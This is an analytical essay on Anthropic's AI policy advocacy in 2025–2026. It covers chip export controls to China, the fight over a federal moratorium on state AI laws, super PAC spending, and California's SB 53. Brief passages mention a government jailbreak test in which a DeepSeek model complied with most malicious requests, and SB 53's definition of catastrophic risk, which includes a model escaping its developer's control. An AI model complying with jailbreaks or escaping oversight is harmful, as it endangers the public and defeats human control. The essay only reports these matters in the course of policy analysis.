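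Nvidia's criticism of Anthropic's examples had some merit. The woman with the false bump was carrying about 200 Intel desktop processors, which nobody uses to train frontier models. Anthropic also cited 53,000 banned chips that reached China through a South Korean company, but by its own figures they were worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost more than $23,000. Its better example came from Singapore, where Anthropic said prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia has since shifted its position, and in December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

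According to Anthropic's comment, Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, and Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million more before the ban. In January, Amodei had treated "millions of chips" as enough to give China powerful AI. The H20 is weaker than the chips he had in mind, but sales on that scale suggest that legal exports have mattered more than smuggling.

The Semiconductor Industry Association urged the government to rethink the AI Diffusion Rule, saying the rule was so complicated and far-reaching that it would damage American chipmakers (Export Compliance Daily, *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* objected that middle-tier countries would respond by gradually building technology that did not depend on Washington.

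Anthropic lost this argument on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, when BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau instead reminded exporters of its existing "catch-all" controls, which depend on what a seller knows about the buyer's plans. That leaves much of the work of detecting front companies to the firm that wants to make the sale.

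### From regulation to statute

Because an administration could drop a rule in a day, supporters of the controls turned to Congress. On 19 December 2025, as the administration moved to license H200 sales, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Reuters reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill.

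Amodei lobbied for it in person. In February 2026 he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. After their meeting, Warren said there would be a Senate version, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). She introduced it in April with the Republican Jim Banks. The same month, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Anthropic also backed a third bill, the Chip Security Act. The table gives the bills' main terms as *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described them on 4 December.

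| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. |
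| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. |

The 30-day review copies a process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), a group that endorses the bill, explains that Congress would have to enact a joint resolution of disapproval to stop a licence. That normally requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so Congress would struggle to block a sale that the president wanted. The review would work mainly as a warning and a source of embarrassment, which makes the fixed ban on Blackwell chips the stronger part of the bill.

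As introduced, the MATCH Act would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies in the statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If allies did not adopt similar controls within 150 days, the US would extend its own rules to more foreign-made equipment. Negotiators have since softened the servicing terms, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

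In the summer, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included all three measures, after technical help from the White House. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove them. It argued that they would weaken America's position in world markets, and called OVERWATCH's 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic left the group over the dispute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Beijing also objected to the bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

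By the end of November, events had helped the bills' supporters more than lobbying had. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that federal investigators were examining whether chips had been illegally rerouted, and that documents showed the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) linked the new interest in Congress to the troubles of Nvidia's chief executive. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass. In the meantime, Washington was allowing H200 sales case by case, though Nvidia had stopped making the chips.

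### Does computing power decide who leads?

Anthropic set out its fullest case for chip export controls in *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition between America and China. The paper describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Washington does nothing, and Chinese models trail by only a few months, run on cheap hardware across much of the world and help the Chinese government repress its citizens and hack its rivals.

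The paper called for money and rules to stop smuggling. It also called for closing two other routes around the controls, the use of foreign data centres and gaps in the limits on chipmaking machines. Anthropic also wanted action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer opens thousands of fraudulent accounts, collects a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. It supported the administration's drive to sell American AI abroad.

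The case for chip export controls depends on the premise that computing power largely determines how good a country's models are. The obvious objection is that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers have released strong "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and American companies use them. After more than three years of controls, Anthropic itself described the American lead only as "at least several months".

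Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by getting around the export controls. There is evidence for this. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because export law covers chip sales but not remote use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint, and estimated that Chinese developers need two to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result.

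But the answer also makes the premise hard to test, because Anthropic can attribute any Chinese lag to the controls and any catching up to cheating. To test it, Anthropic would need to estimate how much of China's progress comes from smuggled chips, rented chips, distillation and its own research. The paper gives no such estimate, so a reader cannot tell how far closing the loopholes would widen the lead.

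A study cited by Anthropic estimates that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If training costs fell fourfold a year and nothing else changed, a country with one-eleventh of the computing power would reach the leader's level about 21 months later, within Anthropic's range of one to two years. But American developers were also increasing the computing power in their training runs fivefold a year, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic cited in its 2025 comment. Combined with cheaper training, that means progress of up to twentyfold a year, which would cut the delay to about ten months. This rough calculation assumes that the gap in computing power stays at elevenfold and that new methods reach both countries at once. A lead of one to two years therefore needs a widening gap in chips or slower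 copying of American methods, and probably both.

### Do the controls keep chips out of China?

In its 2025 comment, Anthropic used the same Epoch analysis to argue that the controls had slowed China. Until 2021, the computing power behind Chinese models was growing fast enough to catch up with America's. Since late 2021 it had grown threefold a year, compared with fivefold for American models. At those rates the gap widens by about two-thirds every year. But the first of these chip controls came in 2022, after the slowdown had begun, so the controls may have prolonged it but can't have started it. Epoch described at least one of its estimates for individual Chinese models as speculative.

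The figures on Chinese chipmaking are more persuasive. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, according to which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In 2025 Huawei's newest AI chip did about half as much work per watt as Nvidia's best, and only about a fifth of the chips made for an earlier model were free of defects. These figures cover only Huawei's output, and Chinese developers can use other chips too. On the elevenfold estimate, China would have about 8% of the two countries' combined computing power, counting only what it would still have after America tightened the rules.

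In January 2025, Amodei answered the usual objection that smuggling makes export controls unworkable by arguing that smuggling is hard to do at scale. He said people can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips are physically difficult to move in secret. In the largest case since then, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At H100 prices, that would be at most about 100,000 chips, and fewer if they were newer models. The alleged ring could have supplied twice as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly owned in total. Even so, the authorities detected it, and it would have supplied only a tenth of the million chips that Amodei thought hard to smuggle.

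His argument about smuggling has held up fairly well, but smuggling was only part of the problem. Legal H20 sales and rented foreign data centres provided far more computing power than chips smuggled in fake baby bumps. OVERWATCH's provision on remote use and its ban on Blackwell chips address these routes directly, so the 2026 bills target the problem better than much of what Anthropic wrote about smuggling in 2025.

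A longer-term objection is that the controls will push China to build a chip industry that no later control can touch. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, through industrial plans such as Made in China 2025, with poor results. It expects tighter limits on chipmaking machines to keep the results poor. Mast made the same case when his committee approved the MATCH Act, saying that without these machines China cannot make its own advanced chips and "likely won't be able to for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

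How worrying this is depends on when powerful AI arrives, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a detailed attack on the May paper. If AI transforms national power within two years, Huawei has no time to catch up and the controls are worthwhile. If it takes ten years or more, China may have an independent supply of chips by then, and America will have used up its leverage early. Anthropic's confidence in chip controls depends largely on its forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

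### Would a lead bring military dominance?

In June 2026 Amodei said that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like US Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic had claimed in a paper in May that a government could deploy new AI abilities, such as coordinating swarms of drones or finding software flaws, within weeks.

Ding draws the opposite conclusion from history. In his research on electricity, armies took decades to benefit, mostly through better communications, transport and supply rather than spectacular weapons. He also disagrees with Amodei's claim that China would make better military use of equally good AI. He notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and his own research finds that China's military uses civilian technology much less efficiently than America's. Even at OpenAI, in an experiment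 where AI wrote all the code for a product, three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code.

Ding's argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's point about factories, is much weaker for cyberattacks than for tanks and ships. With Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security flaws in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the same model a few weeks earlier could have exploited many of those flaws. Ding answers that defenders may gain as much from such models as attackers do, but defenders have to get the model first, which is an argument for a lead. The lead need not be long, since a few months would have been enough to repair Firefox. Amodei's image of swordsmen, however, depends on a three-year gap, which is longer than Anthropic thinks the controls can achieve.

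404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's essay on DeepSeek as a choice between all-powerful AI in American hands and all-powerful AI in Chinese hands. Amodei later proposed that a coalition of democracies hold military dominance. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and accept limits on using AI against their own citizens. Other countries could join by meeting the same standards, and ideally all of them eventually would. He called MATCH and OVERWATCH a good first step.

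The coalition would be voluntary, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The MATCH Act, by contrast, gives allies 150 days to agree with Washington. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands would suffer economically from a decision made mostly in another country. Amodei wants membership to be attractive, but the bills before Congress contain much more detail about what allies must give up than about what they would receive.

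### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Amodei told senators in 2023 that a lead gives America room to be strict with its own companies, and this argument connects chip controls to Anthropic's original purpose. In the May paper, Anthropic added that a large lead would bring more influence in safety talks with China, and that in a close race companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate.

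Anthropic supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. These are good reasons to want the most dangerous abilities to appear first in America.

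They do not show that American companies would use a lead to slow down. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and chip controls do not change that. In the better of the two futures Anthropic describes, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and new models make sudden leaps in ability. The paper mentions "breathing room" to set rules but does not say what developers should do more slowly, or for how long.

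*Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a different use for chip controls, in connection with a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. On that view, knowing where the chips are is valuable because governments could then stop everyone, including American developers. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement could serve either purpose.

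Ding says that controls could make safety worse. He cites a theoretical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors increases the danger when ability matters little to the outcome but can reduce it when ability matters more. He also expects tighter chip controls to damage cooperation with China, particularly if the two countries ever want to use devices on the chips to verify an agreement. Ding concedes that the controls might still be justified despite this harm, but complains that Anthropic does not acknowledge it. His complaint is fair. The paper says that talks go best when America is far ahead. A large lead may strengthen America's bargaining position, but a government that believes its rival is trying to lock in a permanent advantage has little reason to trust that rival's safety proposals.

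### Whose interests do the controls serve?

The controls help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors that sell similar models for less. They may also leave more chips for American buyers, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that a chip shortage was limiting American developers. Its proposals on distillation would protect its products most directly. The company calls the practice illicit while asking Congress to clarify that it is illegal. Ding doubts that a firm that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is the right one to complain about copying.

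Still, commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well. OpenAI and Google face the same Chinese rivals and chip shortage, yet they stayed in the trade group that tried to stop the bills. Anthropic has quarrelled in public with Nvidia, a major supplier, and lobbied for OVERWATCH while the White House's AI adviser was fighting it. A company that cared only about profit would probably have let others lobby for the controls. Amodei also told senators in 2023, well before DeepSeek was a serious competitor, that securing the chip supply should come first.

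The case for the controls depends heavily on his forecasts, so whether anyone independent can check them matters more than his motives. Ding observes that many of the people best qualified to criticise the company's views on China now work there, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, and that others hope to be hired.

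## 2025 to 2026: opposing a federal ban on state AI laws

Nvidia was Anthropic's main corporate opponent on chip export controls. When Anthropic defended states' power to regulate AI, its opponents included the White House and much of the AI industry.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Section 43201 would have barred states from passing AI laws or enforcing existing ones, according to *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority*. The moratorium covered far more than frontier models. Tene writes in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures.

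The Senate version made compliance with the ban a condition for receiving certain federal funds. Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to federal money, and the link to funding helped the ban qualify. The change also weakened the ban in theory, since a state could refuse the money and keep its laws.

Supporters said the moratorium would prevent an unworkable patchwork of rules. A developer usually sells the same AI model throughout the country, so it could face fifty different sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting requirements, and the strictest state could end up setting the rule for everyone. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen among the supporters. The measure was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta,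 according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

On 30 June news outlets reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican senator leading the effort to pass the ban, had agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. But by the end of the day Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the ban, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's notice *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). At about 4:30 the next morning, senators adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1.

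The margin overstates the opposition. The Markup (2025) attributes the defeat to a handful of Republicans who joined a united Democratic party, and once they had the votes, other senators had little reason to go on record supporting a measure that would fail. Those Republicans objected to deepfakes, lost jobs and federal interference with the states, not the dangers that Amodei describes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November, Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws.

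### Two years against ten

Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June 2025. In passages quoted by Quartz, he called it "far too blunt an instrument". He believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and in ten years "all bets are off".

Amodei's argument depended on the ban far outlasting the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, a ban passed in 2025 would have lasted for about eight more years. Any rules for that time would have had to come from Congress, which had no plan for them. Amodei called this "the worst of both worlds", because the states would be unable to act and there would be no national policy. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic already preferred a federal law to state regulation.

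The argument is much weaker if powerful AI is far away. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median forecast, the moratorium would have expired five years before it. But some of the dangers don't depend on full automation. For example, Claude Mythos Preview made AI-enabled cyberattacks a pressing concern within a year of the Senate vote.

A supporter of the moratorium could also reply that Congress can lift the ban at any time, for example if AI became dangerous in 2027. But Congress would have to move quickly under less pressure than before, because companies that face no state laws have less reason to want a single federal one and can oppose all regulation. Congress's record since the vote supports Amodei. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a relatively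 toothless one about electricity costs. By then several states had passed disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, which the moratorium would have blocked.

### Frontier laws and other AI laws

The objection that state laws create a patchwork is strongest against laws on frontier safety. A state can regulate how local employers use AI to screen job applicants without much effect elsewhere, but it cannot regulate the training of a frontier model for its own residents alone. SB 1047, for example, would have applied California's rules to developers based in other states.

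Differences between state laws have probably caused only modest practical problems so far, because disclosure laws mostly require documents, and a developer can reuse much of the same safety framework in several states. The problems would grow if states started blocking releases. If Illinois approved a model and New York rejected it, the developer might have to withhold it from New Yorkers, while an attacker in Illinois could still use it against a New York hospital. The case for a single federal rule therefore gets stronger as Anthropic moves from asking for disclosure to asking for binding tests.

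The burden on small firms is mainly an argument against AI laws other than the frontier laws. California's and New York's frontier laws exempt smaller companies, and Anthropic (2026) has said that transparency rules should cover only the companies building the most powerful models. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, dealt with AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it could apply to businesses that had only bought the software. Fifty different laws of that kind would be a serious problem for a start-up without a legal department.

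Supporters of preemption also argue that national security is a federal matter. This argument applies to laws about biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the federal government has classified knowledge that no state has, but it has little to do with laws about hiring software or deepfakes. Anthropic partly agrees, since its 2024 paper on testing left classified tests to government agencies. But federal responsibility for national security is mainly a reason for Congress to act. A state doesn't need classified information to require a developer to publish its safety framework, and publication doesn't stop a federal agency from running its own tests.

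Two of the main arguments for preemption apply best to the laws that Anthropic most wants, although the moratorium would mostly have stopped other kinds of legislation. Amodei's argument supports letting states regulate powerful AI, but it gives little reason to preserve Colorado's rules on hiring.

### An order in place of a law

After the Senate removed the ban, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off part of a federal broadband fund from any state whose AI laws count as "onerous", reviving the financial pressure the Senate had rejected in July.

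An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself override a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with a valid federal law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The government's position is especially hard to argue on frontier safety, because Congress has passed no frontier safety statute that a state disclosure law could conflict with.

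The administration has had more success with political pressure than in court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In a December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei lists Utah among five states where Anthropic has promoted bills stronger than SB 53. The letter therefore helped stop the kind of law Anthropic wanted, though Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

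Colorado also retreated after the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over its AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a different legal theory. Under its proposed policy statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast was still watching for a court ruling on the commission's theory or in a case brought by the task force.

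### What Congress might offer in return

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The first substantial response came on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

Their draft proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

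A three-year freeze enacted in the summer of 2026, though shorter than the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, would have lasted until the summer of 2029, a year or more after the dates by which Amodei thought powerful AI likely. By his reasoning, the length of the ban matters less than whether adequate federal rules are in force while it lasts. The 2025 moratorium included no such rules, while the 2026 draft included audits, so the dispute in 2026 was largely about whether the federal protections were worth what the states would give up.

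Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would restrict the states more narrowly. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing.

This addresses the objections of many of the Republicans who rebelled in 2025, but it is more awkward for Anthropic, because the company has asked for regulation in the three areas closed to the states. If the federal rules are strong, Anthropic gains a national standard and loses little, but if they are weak, the bill stops states from improving on them while leaving most other state AI laws in place.

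### The money

While Congress debated the ban, both sides spent money to influence the next congressional elections. Much of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit with allied super PACs that favours stronger safeguards.

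Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group's stated priorities are:

- transparency about frontier models and how their developers manage risk;
- a strong federal framework, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards";
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

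These policies are close to Anthropic's own requests. In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit, arguing that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself. That argument is reasonable for transparency rules but weaker for chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Early reports said the money would support candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had forbidden this use of its first gift. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then the group had looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future, but Transformer concluded that it might be a "paper tiger". When it announced the second gift, Anthropic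 (2026) said neither donation could be used to influence an election. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei had personally given $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns.

The restriction probably mattered less than Transformer feared. A nonprofit of this type cannot make electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on politics. Every dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education therefore lets the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. The group also found other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million.

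| | Public First network | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Public First Action | Had claimed $125 million by April 2026 and disclosed $50 million of it; just over $20 million left after the November election |
| Money that cannot go to elections | Anthropic's $40 million | No similar restriction reported |
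| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $15 million for him | More than $8.1 million against him |

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The June primary was the most expensive contest between the two networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on it at $21.3 million, slightly less than the table does, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though the side supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the other.

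Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who had co-written a frontier safety law, and this may discourage other legislators from writing one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters in the district wanted less regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

Both networks then became more careful. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina's Senate election, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

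Public First's results were mixed. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican congressman who lost, and $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost the general election. White's widely repeated $250 million total is a poor measure of AI companies' influence because it includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats.

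It is hard to tell whether any of this money changed a result in November. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans were losing in many competitive races anyway, and anger about data centres was high. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### After the midterms

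Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a ban like the one in 2025 has little chance once the new members take their seats in January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any law that protected people more.

Amodei wrote similarly in December that federal law should mainly be a floor rather than a ceiling. He also conceded that the preemption language in a draft bill leaked from Anthropic earlier in the year had been too broad. By his account, the company had spent most of 2025 and 2026 on the defensive, fighting several preemption attempts and funding opposition to Leading the Future. Much of this work was private and is hard to verify, but his article and the $40 million are public and consistent with his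 account.

A federal floor solves the problem Amodei identified in 2025, because states could still act if Congress set its standard too low. It does much less for companies that want one national rulebook, since the strictest states could keep adding requirements. Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits, and a developer could then argue in court that the federal law overrides the state's.

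The president could also veto any new statute. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects members of Congress to want strict regulation and hopes the threat of a veto will push them towards a lighter law. A stalemate seems at least as likely, and it would leave states free to write frontier safety laws, though they would risk federal lawsuits and losing broadband money.

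## 2025 to 2026: disclosure laws and California's SB 53

California had already used that freedom. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the country's first law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. This disclosure law makes developers publish how they assess and manage these risks but lets them choose their own safety standard. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, and much of it resembles a proposal the company published in July.

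### The case for starting with disclosure

A legislature needs to know roughly what form a danger will take to write a detailed safety rule. Legislatures usually don't know this about frontier models, so they may enforce the wrong things, as Anthropic had warned in the dispute over SB 1047. Disclosure laws require less of this knowledge. Developers publish their tests and report their accidents, and legislators use the record to write better rules later.

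Anthropic made a similar argument in March 2025, in its response to a draft report on frontier models by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. It called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology. It also pointed out that no law required a frontier developer to have a safety policy, even one of its own choosing, or to publish the tests it ran.

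One argument for this approach is that regulators know far less than the companies they regulate. A developer has watched its model fail and seen test results that nobody else has. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the experts compared the situation with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. A duty to publish internal research might have given the public that knowledge years earlier.

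The other argument for disclosure rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Disclosure helps society learn some of this earlier, without committing anyone to a rule that may be wrong.

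Anthropic's own record shows how easily a detailed rule could miss a danger. Its July 2025 proposal would have required every developer to address the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of misaligned models. It did not list cyberattacks, but they prompted Amodei to call for binding tests eleven months later.

But disclosure does not stop a dangerous release while evidence accumulates. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage the committee quotes, warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities suddenly jump. Legislators can learn from a run of small cyberattacks and tighten the rules after each one, but they cannot learn about engineered plagues that way.

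### Anthropic's July 2025 proposal

Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* on 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The company offered the paper as a model for state, federal or international rules.

The proposal would cover only the largest developers, which a law might identify by computing power, spending, revenue or their models' test scores. Anthropic suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, as possible cut-offs. Each covered developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and reduce unreasonable risks, and would certify that it was following the framework. With each new model it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. It could redact sensitive details.

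Anthropic also wanted to make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own framework, partly to protect employees who expose such lies. Whistleblower laws commonly cover people who report breaches of the law, and a company that ignored its own voluntary policy might not have broken any law. If the lie is illegal, the existing protections apply to an employee who reports it.

The proposal relied heavily on those employees because developers would certify their own compliance and no outsider would check it. Anthropic had asked in October 2024 for some way to verify what developers published. The proposal also set no minimum quality for a framework. Anthropic argued that test methods go out of date within months. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving out an auditor.

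### What SB 53 requires

Two days after Anthropic's proposal, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the experts' advice.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the final text, which applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

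Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid would arguably fall outside this definition if a criminal directed the model through it step by step, because the model would then have had meaningful human oversight.

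A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, covering danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection against theft, incidents and the risks of using its own models internally;
- review the framework every year and, after any material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played (a system card can serve as the report);
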